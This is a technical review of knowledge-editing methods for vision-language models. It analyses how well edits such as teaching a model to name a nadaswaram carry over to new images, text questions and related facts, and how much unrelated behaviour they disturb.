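The table gives results for edits made one at a time, with the original model restored after each. All scores are percentages.

| Method | What it changes | Edit success, Qwen3-VL 4B | Image generality, Qwen3-VL 4B | Edit success, Gemma 3 12B | Image generality, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector fine-tuning | The connector | 98.5 | 25.1 | 99.4 | 22.5 |
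| Last-layer fine-tuning | One MLP matrix | 100.0 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 62.4 |
| MEND | The last MLP layer | 92.3 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 62.7 |
| GRACE | A stored output in a later layer | 99.5 | 4.6 | 98.7 | 9.9 |
| WISE, text routing | A copy of one MLP matrix | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 88.7 |
| WISE, image routing | A copy of one MLP matrix | 83.8 | 79.6 | 99.4 | 89.7 |
| IKE | The prompt | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

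None of these methods uses tracing to choose where to edit, so the scores measure how well different kinds of edit carry over to new pictures, not whether localization helps.

Fine-tuning the connector produced the new answer for almost every photograph used in the edits, but for only a quarter of the new photographs. The connector converts each small region of a picture separately and never receives the question. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the edit by distorting the visual tokens of one photograph until the language model outputs "nadaswaram". A nadaswaram with darker wood, photographed from the side, gives the connector different input, so the same distortion may not produce the same word. Rewording the question did much less harm (text generality was 79.7%), which also suggests that the edit depended on that one photograph. The number of weights changed is unlikely to be the reason,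 because Qwen3-VL 4B and Gemma 3 12B had similar scores even though their connectors have 27 million and 4.4 million weights.

Last-layer fine-tuning did better, at 63.4%. By the last layer, the hidden state combines the picture with the question, and the question is the same in both tests. A second photograph probably produces a vector closer to the one the edit was fitted to, so the edit affects it more. Nikandrou and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains the model towards the new answer and away from its old wrong one. It scored 62.8%, so training the model away from "oboe" did not help.

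MEND edits the same layer as last-layer fine-tuning but scored 85.9%, more than 22 points higher. It changes three times as many weights, but its training is probably the more important difference. MEND's auxiliary networks were trained on other CulturalBind concepts, which could enable them to turn the gradient from one photograph into a change that also works for other photographs. The way an editor computes a change can evidently matter a great deal even when the edited layer stays the same.

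In Gemma 3 12B, MEND's image generality fell 23 points to 62.7%. Part of the drop came from edits that failed even on the edit photograph, but the gap between edit success and image generality also grew, from about six points to 24. Last-layer fine-tuning scored almost the same in both models, so the last layer is not obviously a worse place to edit in Gemma. MEND's auxiliary networks may have learned less useful changes for Gemma. Nikandrou and colleagues warn against comparing models too closely because each has its own set of failures. But those sets overlap by at least 90%, so different concepts are unlikely to explain the drop.

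GRACE's stored replacement rarely applies to a photograph of another nadaswaram, so GRACE fails for the opposite reason to SERAC. The original model still handles most new photographs, so GRACE's 4.6% also roughly indicates how often Qwen3-VL 4B names these concepts without any edit.

The same editor, GRACE, does far better on easier pictures. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL 4B with A-OKVQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, and reported 84% image generality. They measured this by replacing each edit image with a semantically similar one and having the model choose from a list of answers. Differences in how the two groups set up GRACE could also have contributed to the higher score.

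The results from Qiu and colleagues also show why image generality should be measured before the edit as well as after. On a second collection, FVQA, GRACE reached 82%, about as high as on A-OKVQA. But the unedited model already answered 48% of the FVQA questions correctly with the new pictures, compared with 15% for A-OKVQA. They had selected these questions because the model failed on the original picture, so almost half of the FVQA errors disappeared when only the picture changed.

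WISE and IKE score highest in CulturalBind, for reasons that have little to do with recognising instruments. When Nikandrou and colleagues trained WISE's routing with unrelated text questions, it learned to keep text questions away from the edited copy but still sent many unrelated picture questions there, which helps to explain the 98.1%. When they trained it with unrelated pictures instead, image generality in Qwen3-VL 4B fell to 79.6%. IKE's prompt contains the word "nadaswaram" whatever the new photograph shows.

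### Repeating the question

Every image-generality test repeats the edit question about another nadaswaram, so a model that gave the same answer for any instrument would score 100%. Even MEND's 85.9% therefore does not show that the edited model can tell a nadaswaram from an oboe.

As with MultEdit, the locality tests are unlikely to expose this. CulturalBind takes its unrelated pictures from VQA-v2, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs, and picks those most similar to the edit. Few of them can both show an oboe and be paired with the same question.

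CulturalBind contains material for a better test. One of its two sources, CROPE, pairs each concept with another that looks similar or has a similar function, and Nikandrou and colleagues kept both concepts in these pairs. After editing one concept, a tester could ask the model the same question about a photograph of the other.

### Editors that locate

VisEdit, DualEdit and LDKE all use some analysis of the model to decide where to edit. Their image generality has been scored only on easier pictures than CulturalBind's. Gu and colleagues tested LDKE and VisEdit on VLKEB, alongside editors that change fixed layers. The table gives edit success first and image generality second.

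| Editor | How it chooses the place | Gemma 3 4B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDKE | A score for each layer, computed for each edit | 96.77 / 96.50 | 97.78 / 98.62 |
| VisEdit | Contribution scores | 96.12 / 95.72 | 93.83 / 92.20 |
| MEND | Fixed late layers | 97.56 / 95.35 | 96.37 / 95.50 |
| Language-model fine-tuning | Fixed late layers | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.30 |
| Vision fine-tuning | Fixed part of the visual side | 90.28 / 34.75 | 93.11 / 83.57 |

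LDKE beat MEND by about one point in Gemma and three in InternVL3.5, but plain fine-tuning of late layers beat both. For LDKE and VisEdit, image generality was within two points of edit success, so almost any edit that worked on the first photograph also worked on the second, whichever layers the method edited. A test this easy is unlikely to show that one edit site is better than another.

Vision fine-tuning, which Gu and colleagues applied to a layer of the image encoder in Gemma and to the connector in InternVL3.5, is the exception. In Gemma, the edit carried over to barely a third of the new photographs. An edit that alters the visual input to the language model can therefore fail on a new photograph, even one that closely resembles the original.

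On MMEdit's generated pictures, DualEdit's image generality was 96.20% in LLaVA-1.5 and 98.05% in BLIP2-OPT, compared with 94.37% and 96.96% for VisEdit. Shi and colleagues also tested DualEdit's two adapters at different layers of BLIP2-OPT, with the gate switched off. Image generality was 92.76% with the adapters at layers 1 and 2, 97.91% with both at layer 10, and 98.05% at the chosen layers, 16 and 19. With both at layer 30, it fell to 52.26% and edit success fell to 54.99%. The two scores differed by less than three points at every depth tested, so the test helped identify where the adapters could work but gave almost no information about where an edit would carry over best.

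Training makes these tests even easier, because all three editors are trained beforehand on variations of example edits and may have learned to handle the particular kind of variation that the benchmark uses. An adapter trained on pairs of similar photographs may not do as well on photographs of two very different nadaswarams.

An editor without this preparation shows larger losses. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined successful edits to LLaVA-1.5 by M-ORE, an editor designed for long streams of corrections. Of these edits, 28.6% did not carry over properly to reworded questions or new images, although they left unrelated answers unchanged. The figure uses the worse of the text and image scores for each edit, so it does not show how many failures came from the images.

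They also found that the deeper layers responded most strongly to the edits. Their editor, ScopeEdit, changes the last seven layers and the connector. Tested one edit at a time on VLKEB, it reached 99.10% image generality in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 99.80% for fine-tuning the language model. The test pictures were again too easy to show any benefit from choosing the layers carefully.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

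Researchers had already tried to edit visual concepts in image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing an answer. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar and colleagues (2021) aimed to change how a classifier uses a feature wherever it appears. For example, a classifier that relies on ordinary wheels to recognise cars might fail on a car with wooden wheels. The researchers wanted to use a few examples to teach it to treat any wooden wheel as a standard one, and then test the change on many images.

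This is a broader kind of generalisation than CulturalBind measures. Fine-tuning a classifier on cars with wooden wheels might help it recognise other such cars, but Santurkar and colleagues ask whether it would also recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. The equivalent for the nadaswaram would be to teach a model what its flaring bell looks like and then check whether the model gets better at recognising other instruments with that kind of bell.

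The method adapts a locate-then-edit technique for image generators. It maps the classifier's internal representation of a new feature to that of a feature the classifier already recognizes. The person making the edit has to specify the new feature, where it is in the picture and which recognized feature it should match. This is easy for wooden wheels, but a nadaswaram has no obvious equivalent among the recognized features, and mapping it to "oboe" would reproduce the mistake the edit is meant to correct.

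Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, removed these requirements and moved from convolutional networks to transformers, which CLIP-style image encoders in vision-language models usually use. Their method learns from data where to edit, rather than relying on the user to mark the feature. They count two images as neighbours if the images are semantically similar, for example because both belong to the same category or subpopulation. That is close to CulturalBind's idea of a second instance. But an edited classifier only has to switch a picture from one existing label to another, while an edited vision-language model has to produce the word "nadaswaram" and connect it with a question.

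### A test set for the nadaswaram

A good test of the nadaswaram edit needs more than one new photograph of a nadaswaram, as well as pictures of other instruments. The question for every picture should be "What is this instrument called?"

| Group | Pictures | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different makes | Instruments of different lengths and woods, with different bells | Nadaswaram |
| Different settings | A temple procession, a wedding stage, a shop, a museum case with no player | Nadaswaram |
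| Partial views | Only the bell, only the mouthpiece end, or an instrument half behind a player's hands | Nadaswaram |
| Drawings | Line drawings and paintings | Nadaswaram |
| Similar instruments | Oboes and shehnais, which are shorter North Indian relatives of the nadaswaram | Oboe or shehnai |
| Familiar setting, different instrument | A wedding stage with only a thavil, the drum that often accompanies the nadaswaram | Thavil |

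The last group checks whether the edit has linked the name to the occasion instead of the instrument. If the edit photograph shows a wedding, a model could learn to output "nadaswaram" for any South Indian wedding and still do well on most ordinary photographs of the instrument.

The tester should run the unedited model on every picture, then report the results for each group separately. With 50 pictures in a group, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so small differences between editing methods on a single concept could easily be due to chance. Repeating the test for several dozen concepts would help more than adding hundreds of pictures of one concept, such as the nadaswaram.

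One number can combine recognition with restraint:

$$D = G - F$$

Here $G$ is the share of nadaswaram pictures that the model names correctly, and $F$ is the share of the other pictures that it wrongly calls "nadaswaram". A model that always answers "nadaswaram" scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and a model that never gives that answer also scores 0. If an editor had $G$ = 86% but $F$ = 60%, $D$ would be only 0.26. An editor with $G$ = 70% and $F$ = 5% would score 0.65, although its image generality is lower.

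The tester should also measure how similar each nadaswaram picture is to the edit photograph, using an image encoder that the edited model does not contain. Plotting the model's answers against this similarity would show how closely a picture must resemble the edit photograph for the edit to work. With GRACE, the edit should stop working abruptly once pictures differ slightly from that photograph. With a change to the weights, success may decline more gradually. The most useful way to compare two sites for such an edit would be to count how many of the least similar nadaswarams the model gets right after each edit, at the same $F$.

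## Testing the edit in text-only questions and on related facts

A model that has learned to call a photographed instrument a nadaswaram may still be unable to say where people play it, even if it has that fact stored. Portability tests check for this failure. In the CulturalBind results from Nikandrou and colleagues, every editor scored between 7% and 28% on these tests, even those that almost always taught the right name.

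### Portability after a single edit

The text questions, such as one about the shape of a nadaswaram's bell, name the concept and come without a picture. The image questions come with the photograph used for the edit and don't name the concept. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Text, Qwen3-VL 4B | Text, Qwen3-VL 8B | Text, Gemma 3 12B | Image, Qwen3-VL 4B | Image, Qwen3-VL 8B | Image, Gemma 3 12B |
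|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 15.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 19.4 |
| Connector fine-tuning | 15.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 14.0 | 19.2 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| MEND | 12.7 | 17.8 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| WISE, text routing | 7.2 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| IKE | 15.8 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 23.2 | 28.1 |

A question without a picture never passes through the connector, so fine-tuning the connector cannot change the answer. The table's text scores for connector fine-tuning must therefore also be the unedited model's scores. GRACE, which rarely applies its stored replacement to a new question, has exactly the same scores. No editor improved text portability by more than 0.1 points over this baseline, and most made it worse.

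This result is less damning than it looks because the text question already contains the word "nadaswaram". The edit taught the model only to link a picture to that word and added no information about the shape of the bell. Text portability here mostly measures what the model could already answer and how much of that ability the edit damaged.

Image portability is the more interesting test, because a model that can now name the instrument should be better able to recall facts about it. GRACE is again a rough baseline, since it leaves the original model to answer nearly all of these questions. Last-layer fine-tuning, MEND and WISE scored below GRACE in all three models. Only connector fine-tuning and IKE scored above it.

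Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a random sample of 2,724 answers before and after editing. Only 12–23% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the test. Editing corrected 236 answers and damaged 198. They conclude that the low scores reflect a gap that existed before the edit, not errors it introduced.

That conclusion fits the text questions well, but it only describes the problem with the picture questions and doesn't explain it. Before the edit, the model failed to recognise the instrument, which alone could have kept it from recalling the related facts. After the edit supplied the name, the model still couldn't recall most of them.

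The absolute percentages deserve less attention than the differences. The unedited Qwen3-VL 4B scored 39.5% on questions about visual attributes over the whole of CulturalBind, compared with 15.7% here. The two experiments probably scored answers differently, because harder concepts cannot explain the whole gap. The edits cover roughly three quarters of the test images, so the model would have to score above 100% on the remaining quarter to average 39.5% overall.

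### How much the name is worth

An edit that teaches a model to recognise a concept can help only with facts the model can retrieve once it has the name. Nikandrou and colleagues measured this in the unedited models by adding the concept's name to the encyclopedic questions and keeping the picture. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 34.5% in Qwen3-VL 4B and from 26.8% to 45.2% in Gemma 3 12B. The gain, about 11 to 18 points on average, was probably larger for concepts the model could not recognise. Even with the name, the models got more than half of the questions wrong.

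Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated these causes question by question. They tested four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and counted a thing as recognised if the model accepted its true name and rejected three false ones. On 13–21% of all questions, the model recognised the thing but answered correctly only when the question named it. More often, the model answered wrongly even with the name. This happened on 37–38% of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and on 51–64% of questions about plants and animals. For celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, naming the thing fixed only about a third of the errors that models made despite recognising it.

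The gap looks much larger in tests that exclude facts the model lacks. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) kept only questions where the model identified the pictured thing and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. Seven older models answered an average of 84.70% of these questions correctly when given the name and an uninformative image, such as random pixels, but only 42.05% when given the picture without the name.

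The way questions were selected somewhat favours the version with the name, because the filter used the same wording as the text test and removed questions that a model could guess from the version without the name. This is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 points. The gap was widest for adding or multiplying a handwritten digit and another number, which needs no encyclopedic facts. The models scored 98.66% when the question contained the digit and 31.28% when it referred to "the digit in the image". The cause of the gap therefore affects more than the recall of stored facts.

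Portability scores would be easier to interpret if they accounted for what the name is worth. One way is to report the share of the available improvement that the edit achieves:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{named}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{edited}}$ are the accuracies before and after the edit on picture questions that omit the name, and $A_{\text{named}}$ is the unedited model's accuracy when the questions include it. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions about pictured instruments correctly before the edit, 22% after it, and 40% when given the names. Then $R$ is 0.1, meaning the edit raises accuracy by a tenth as much as giving the names does. The 22% score alone would not distinguish this model from one that had never learned the other facts.

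### Recognising the picture too late

A popular explanation for the gap is that the model identifies what a picture shows only after the layers that recall facts have finished. Cohen and colleagues developed this account in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, using pictures that each model could already name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when they named the subject and 27.6% when they referred to its picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. When a question asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, a common mistake was to give that person's own name, as if the model had identified the person but had too few layers left to recall the relative.

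To find out when identification happens, Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify the subjects of two pictures in separate runs. At a chosen layer, they copied the hidden states of the visual tokens from one run into the other. If the model had already extracted the information for its answer from the original picture, the copied states would not change that answer. The model usually named the subject of the copied picture when the copying happened at any layer up to about 20 of 32, and the original subject when it happened later. When the two subjects were of different kinds, such as a basketball player and a company logo, copying at any layer up to 14 changed the answer every time.

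This shows when the visual tokens stop mattering, which is the latest point at which the model could identify the subject. To test whether this happens earlier, Cohen and colleagues froze the visual tokens in their early state until layer 20, while the other tokens could still attend to them. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed many layers of processing before it could identify most subjects. But of two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a newer model, one still identified more than 30% of its subjects and the other almost 50% when the language model's layers never updated the visual tokens before layer 20.

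The gap between text and picture questions was no smaller in percentage points for subjects identified early, although it should have been if lack of time were the whole problem. With a CLIP encoder, accuracy fell by 18.2 points for subjects identified early and by 15.4 points for the rest. With a SigLIP encoder, it fell by 18.3 and 17.0 points. The models had higher text accuracy on the early group, and as a share of text accuracy, that group lost slightly less (41% compared with 45% for CLIP, and 44% compared with 50% for SigLIP). Either way, early identification made little difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is present in the visual tokens but does not reach the question's tokens until the middle layers. On this account, the delay is in transferring the information rather than in recognizing the subject.

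The best causal support for the account is still the experiment in which Venhoff and colleagues copied early MLP outputs from text-only models into LLaVA models and recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. But the copied outputs probably contain more than the subject's identity. The text-only model had read the name, and its early MLP layers may already have added the relevant facts. The experiment may therefore show that the LLaVA models lack those facts, but not that recognizing the subject earlier would have supplied them.

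A control condition in the same study tests timing more directly. Venhoff and colleagues ran the model once, took the hidden states of the visual tokens from later layers, and put them into earlier layers in a second run. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, states from layers 6–16 went into layers 1–11, which gave the early layers a more fully processed picture and left plenty of layers to recall facts. On average, this recovered only 13% of the lost accuracy across the three LLaVA models, slightly less than copying the text-only outputs to random positions. One possible reason is that the early layers can't use an identity in the form that later layers produce. The information probably has to arrive early enough, but it also has to resemble what a written name would produce.

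### Testing the account by editing the connector

Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that late recognition may explain low image portability, since most of their editors change the second half of the language model. This explanation has to be slightly different for their models than for LLaVA, because Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a close relative of Qwen3-VL, identify familiar pictures early. But even a model that usually recognises things early may not identify an unfamiliar object, such as a nadaswaram, until the edited layer.

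Last-layer fine-tuning and MEND are extreme cases because both change only the last layer, so no later layer can connect the new name with anything else before the model outputs its next word. Such an edit can make the word "nadaswaram" more likely, but it can't lead the model to retrieve the region where people play the instrument. It may even make "nadaswaram" more likely when the answer should be a region, which would help to explain why both methods scored below the GRACE baseline.

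Moving the edit before the first language-model layer did not solve the problem. Connector fine-tuning acts there, and the timing account predicts that it would do much better. It beat last-layer fine-tuning by only 1.9 to 5.0 points, and part of that margin comes from the harm last-layer fine-tuning did. It beat GRACE by 1.0 point in Qwen3-VL 4B, 3.6 in Qwen3-VL 8B and 1.3 in Gemma 3 12B.

This counts against timing as a complete explanation, though it doesn't rule timing out. Distorted visual tokens may produce the word "nadaswaram" in the last few layers without giving the early layers a vector similar to the one the written name would produce. A stronger test would be to train the connector to match the early hidden states that the written name produces, then ask the model about related facts. If portability stayed low for facts the model could recall from the name, timing would be hard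 to defend as the main cause.

IKE, which puts the name into the prompt as text, had the best image portability in all three models, beating GRACE by 2.4, 6.2 and 8.7 points. This fits the account, because the written name passes through all the layers in the usual way. But IKE's prompt also contains 32 retrieved examples, which could have helped for other reasons.

The simplest approach to try after an edit is having the model write the instrument's name before it answers, so that its early layers can use the name. Venhoff and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised scores on picture questions from 28% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 40% to 46% for Gemma 3 12B. Their models were unedited, and the prompt could also have helped in other ways.

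### Changing a fact with a picture and asking about it in words

An edit can also change a fact about a pictured thing instead of its name. Suppose an editor uses a photograph of a nadaswaram and the question "Where does this instrument come from?" to change the model's answer. The model should then give the same new answer to the text-only question "Where does the nadaswaram come from?" Unlike CulturalBind's text portability test, this question tests exactly the fact that the edit was meant to change.

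Fu and colleagues argue that such edits often fail in text because picture questions and text questions use different neurons. They asked about the same thing in both forms and ranked neurons by contribution score, which measures how strongly each neuron pushes the model towards the answer. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the two forms was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons, or at most about two neurons, and 0.022 for the top 1,000. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was around 0.3.

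These overlaps are small but not negligible, since InstructBLIP's language model has about 350,000 such neurons and two random sets of 50 would almost never share one. A more serious difficulty is that some of the selected neurons may have little to do with the question. When InstructBLIP was asked about the Angora rabbit's country of origin, a leading text neuron favoured "England", "Australia" and "Germany", while a leading picture neuron favoured "hole", "golf" and "course". The picture neuron is unlikely to hold anything about rabbits and may simply be active whenever InstructBLIP receives an image.

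When the question included both the picture and the name, the top neurons in InstructBLIP overlapped by about 0.93 with those for the picture alone, and hardly at all with those for the text question. Adding the name barely changed which neurons ranked highest. Comparing picture questions about unrelated subjects could show whether these neurons are specific to the subject. If those questions also shared most of their top neurons, the overlap would mainly reflect the type of input, not where the model holds a particular fact.

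The editing results are a more direct test. The table shows how often each edited model gave the new answer, first for the picture question and then for the text question. FiNE is an editing method that also changes high-scoring neurons but does not treat picture and text neurons separately.

| Editor | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.6 / 28.1 | 99.6 / 26.6 | 99.8 / 27.8 |
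| FiNE | 86.5 / 68.3 | 97.0 / 92.7 | 92.3 / 79.8 |
| DECODE | 91.7 / 96.3 | 91.1 / 94.5 | 97.6 / 92.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 / 98.2 | 100.0 / 99.7 | 98.8 / 98.2 |

SERAC has by far the largest drop, probably because its classifier failed to match the text question to the edit. The drop provides no evidence about neurons, since SERAC does not change the original weights.

FiNE is more relevant, and its results only partly support the explanation. Its score fell by 18 points in InstructBLIP, where the overlap was tiny, but by only four in LLaVA, where Fu and colleagues also found very little overlap. It fell by 12 in Qwen-VL, which had more overlap. Evidently, an edit can carry over to text even when the top neurons overlap little.

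DECODE trains on the text question in one of its two stages, so its high text scores don't test whether an edit carries over from pictures to text. Plain fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because Fu and colleagues do not specify whether they used picture questions, text questions or both for training. If they used both, its text score of 98.2% in InstructBLIP shows only that it fitted its training examples. If they used only picture questions, the edit carried over almost perfectly, which is difficult to reconcile with separate pathways. Even then, fine-tuning may have damaged the model so broadly that it gives the new answer to questions that have little to do with the edit. Fine-tuning's locality scores, which measure how similar the model's outputs are before and after the edit, were just 32% on text and 21% with pictures in InstructBLIP.

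The best evidence comes from a test partway through DECODE's training, after Fu and colleagues had edited the picture neurons but before they edited the text neurons. They had trained this first edit only on picture questions, in neurons chosen for those questions. InstructBLIP then gave the new answer to 84.0% of the picture questions and 86.7% of the text questions, so the edit worked just as well in text. In LLaVA, the figures were 88.5% and 63.9%, so most of the edit carried over to text, but not all of it.

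The InstructBLIP figure needs some caution because Fu and colleagues report almost identical scores, all within 0.3 points, for a model that went through the text stage and then the picture stage. Either the picture stage wiped out nearly every effect of the text stage, or the table contains a mistake. LLaVA's results do not have this problem, and they also show that the picture stage can affect answers to text questions. LLaVA gave the new answer to 65.9% of text questions after the text stage alone and to 94.5% after both stages.

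Separate neurons may therefore make edits less likely to carry over from picture questions to text questions, but the pathways can't be fully separate. Both sets of neurons feed into the same residual stream, and changing a picture neuron affects a text question whenever that neuron is active. Training an editor on both kinds of question makes sense for someone who needs the new answer in both, but the text score then measures edit success rather than carry-over. A test of carry-over has to use an editor trained on picture questions alone.

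Models that generate images as well as text have related problems, although they must also turn knowledge into pixels. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) tested whether facts edited through text appeared in the pictures these models generated, and found that only about an eighth to a quarter of the success in text carried over. In the other direction, *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) found that models trained on images of new knowledge could often reproduce it in pictures but not in text-only answers. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes the same mismatch for things such as film posters, which a model may draw well from memory but describe badly. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that unlearning can also be inconsistent between text and images, which could leave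 harmful content reachable through one of them.

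## Checking what else changed, after one edit and after many

An edit that teaches a model to name the nadaswaram may also change answers that should stay the same. Locality tests check for this damage, and how much they find depends mostly on how closely their questions resemble the edit. In InternVL3.5, LDKE, the editor from Gu and colleagues, preserved all answers to unrelated text questions and 99.78% of answers about unrelated pictures. But on another benchmark, which used unrelated questions about the edited picture itself, only 23.54% of answers stayed the same.

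### Unrelated text and unrelated pictures

The easiest test is a question without a picture, such as "Who wrote *Don Quixote*?" A slightly harder one is a question about an unrelated photograph. Nikandrou and colleagues ran both tests after single edits to Qwen3-VL 4B. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
| Connector fine-tuning | 93.0 | 77.7 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 75.7 | 84.2 |
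| MEND | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GRACE | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| WISE, text routing | 93.0 | 38.4 |
| WISE, image routing | 92.9 | 72.9 |
| IKE | 23.4 | 31.7 |

Connector fine-tuning cannot affect the answer to a question without a picture, so its text locality should be 100%. It scored 93.0%, and the missing 7 points probably come from the scoring method. GRACE and WISE with text routing also scored 93.0%, which suggests that this is the highest score any editor could reach here. Last-layer fine-tuning scored about 17 points below that.

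A high text score is not evidence of a good edit site when the editor changes only the visual side of a model. The score can be just as misleading for WISE with text routing, which keeps text questions away from the edited weights but changed more than 60% of the answers about unrelated pictures. A text-only test would not have detected those changes.

The unrelated photographs in this test had an average similarity of 0.688 to the edit photographs, not far below the 0.756 for second photographs of the same concept. But the test changes the question along with the picture, so an editor that had attached "nadaswaram" to the words "What is this instrument called?" would usually pass.

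### The same question about a different picture

Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this failure in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*. In their example, an edit makes a model answer that a boy's shoes are black. When asked a similar question, the edited model still answers "black" if it is given a picture of yellow shoes or no picture at all. They call this transient blindness, meaning that the edited model relies on the question's wording and neglects the image. "Transient" seems to mean that the problem affects only questions resembling the edit, since nothing in their tests suggests that it wears off.

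Han and colleagues' test, De-VQA, uses four questions: the edit question, a similar one, an unrelated one about another picture, and an unrelated one that needs no picture. It pairs each question with the edit picture, the picture that belongs to the similar question, an unrelated picture, and no picture, which gives 16 combinations. One of these is the edit itself, ordinary locality tests use two, and De-VQA measures seven others.

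The table gives results for six of these in MiniGPT-4. The scores are the percentage of answers that differed from the edited answer, so a low score means the model often gave the edited answer where it probably should not have. The last column shows results for MEND trained with an extra loss term.

| Question | Picture | MEND | MEND with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit question | Similar | 1.0 | 52.0 |
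| Edit question | Unrelated | 3.0 | 62.0 |
| Edit question | None | 8.5 | 76.0 |
| Similar question | Edit picture | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| Similar question | Its own | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| Similar question | None | 23.0 | 88.0 |

After a MEND edit, the model gave the new answer to the edit question almost regardless of the picture. Yet MEND scored 99.8% on ordinary text locality and 88.7% on ordinary image locality in the same model. Other editors had the same problem in BLIP2-OPT. When the edit question came with an unrelated picture, the model avoided the edited answer only 4.7% of the time after fine-tuning and 5.9% after a SERAC edit. It never did so after edits with LiveEdit, which was designed for long sequences of edits.

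The scoring counts any answer other than the edited one as a pass, so an editor whose edits fail will score well. T-Patcher, which adds a few new neurons for each edit, scored 54% in MiniGPT-4 when the edit question came with an unrelated picture, but only 20% of its edits had worked. Ordinary locality doesn't distinguish between a model that gives the edited answer and one that gives some other new answer. It would be better to report separately how often the model gives the original answer, the edited answer and any other answer.

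Another problem with the fourth row of the table is that the test counts "black" as a failure even when it is the right answer, as it is if the similar question is "What color are the shoes of this boy?" and the picture is the one from the edit. Some other results are hard to believe. An editor called LEMoE apparently gave the new answer to only about a quarter of the edit questions when they were shown with their own pictures, but to all of them when they were shown with unrelated pictures.

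None of this accounts for the result for MEND. Its edits worked 99.7% of the time, but the edited model also wrongly answered "nadaswaram" in 97–99% of cases when the edit question was asked with an oboe or a bus in the picture.

Han and colleagues think the cause is that editing changes the word tokens much more than the visual tokens. They traced which tokens influenced the answer most and found that the share of visual tokens among them fell in the layers MEND had edited. They also compared the model's output distributions before and after editing. On questions similar to the edit, the distributions changed only about 2% as much at the visual tokens as at the word tokens. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model produces its answer from the last word token. A successful edit has to change something there whether or not the model still uses the picture.

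To fix this, they add three of the combinations to MEND's training: the edit question with an unrelated picture, the edit question with no picture, and the similar question with its own picture. An extra loss penalises any change in the model's output on these inputs. Scores also improved on combinations not used in training. For example, the score for the edit question with a similar picture rose from 1% to 52%, though the model still gave the edited answer for almost half of these pictures. Edit success hardly changed, at 99.4%.

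Ordinary image locality also seems to get worse. It fell from 95.6% to 80.5% in BLIP2-OPT. In MiniGPT-4 it fell from 88.7% to 69.0% according to three of Han and colleagues' tables, although a fourth gives 89.0%.

Han and colleagues also tried using MEND to edit the visual side of MiniGPT-4 instead of the language model. They report that the edited model gave an answer other than the edited one for 94.5% of unrelated pictures. But editing there also lowered edit success and generality by more than 20 points, so part of the improvement must come from edits that failed.

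### Other questions about the edited picture

If the photograph used for the nadaswaram edit shows a player in a red shirt, the edited model should still answer "red" when asked the shirt's color. FGVEdit, a benchmark with questions about different details of the same picture, tests this. The table shows Gu and colleagues' results in percent, with text locality first and same-image locality second.

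| Editor | BLIP2-OPT | Gemma 3 4B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model fine-tuning | 76.93 / 35.86 | 70.21 / 23.36 | 56.48 / 17.64 |
| Vision fine-tuning | 100 / 24.38 | 100 / 7.87 | 100 / 4.85 |
| VisEdit | 100 / 47.83 | 100 / 43.28 | 100 / 16.32 |
| MEND | 98.43 / 71.59 | 97.23 / 62.81 | 96.43 / 19.83 |
| LDKE | 100 / 86.18 | 100 / 65.24 | 100 / 23.54 |

Vision fine-tuning has perfect text locality but the worst same-image locality in all three models. After this fine-tuning, Gemma gave the new answer to only 18% of the edit questions, but it changed 92% of its answers to unrelated questions about the same pictures.

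Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to "feature entanglement", meaning that the model represents the edited fact and unrelated details of the same picture in very similar ways. In BLIP2-OPT, unrelated questions about the edited picture were nearly as similar to the edit as related ones (68% against 75%), while the similarity averaged 17.3% for unrelated text.

These numbers explain why the text test is so easy. An edit that affects everything above, say, 50% similarity would leave unrelated text alone but change the answer about the shirt. Training the editor to keep the shirt answer unchanged is also difficult, because nearly the same hidden state has to produce a new answer to one question and the old answer to the other.

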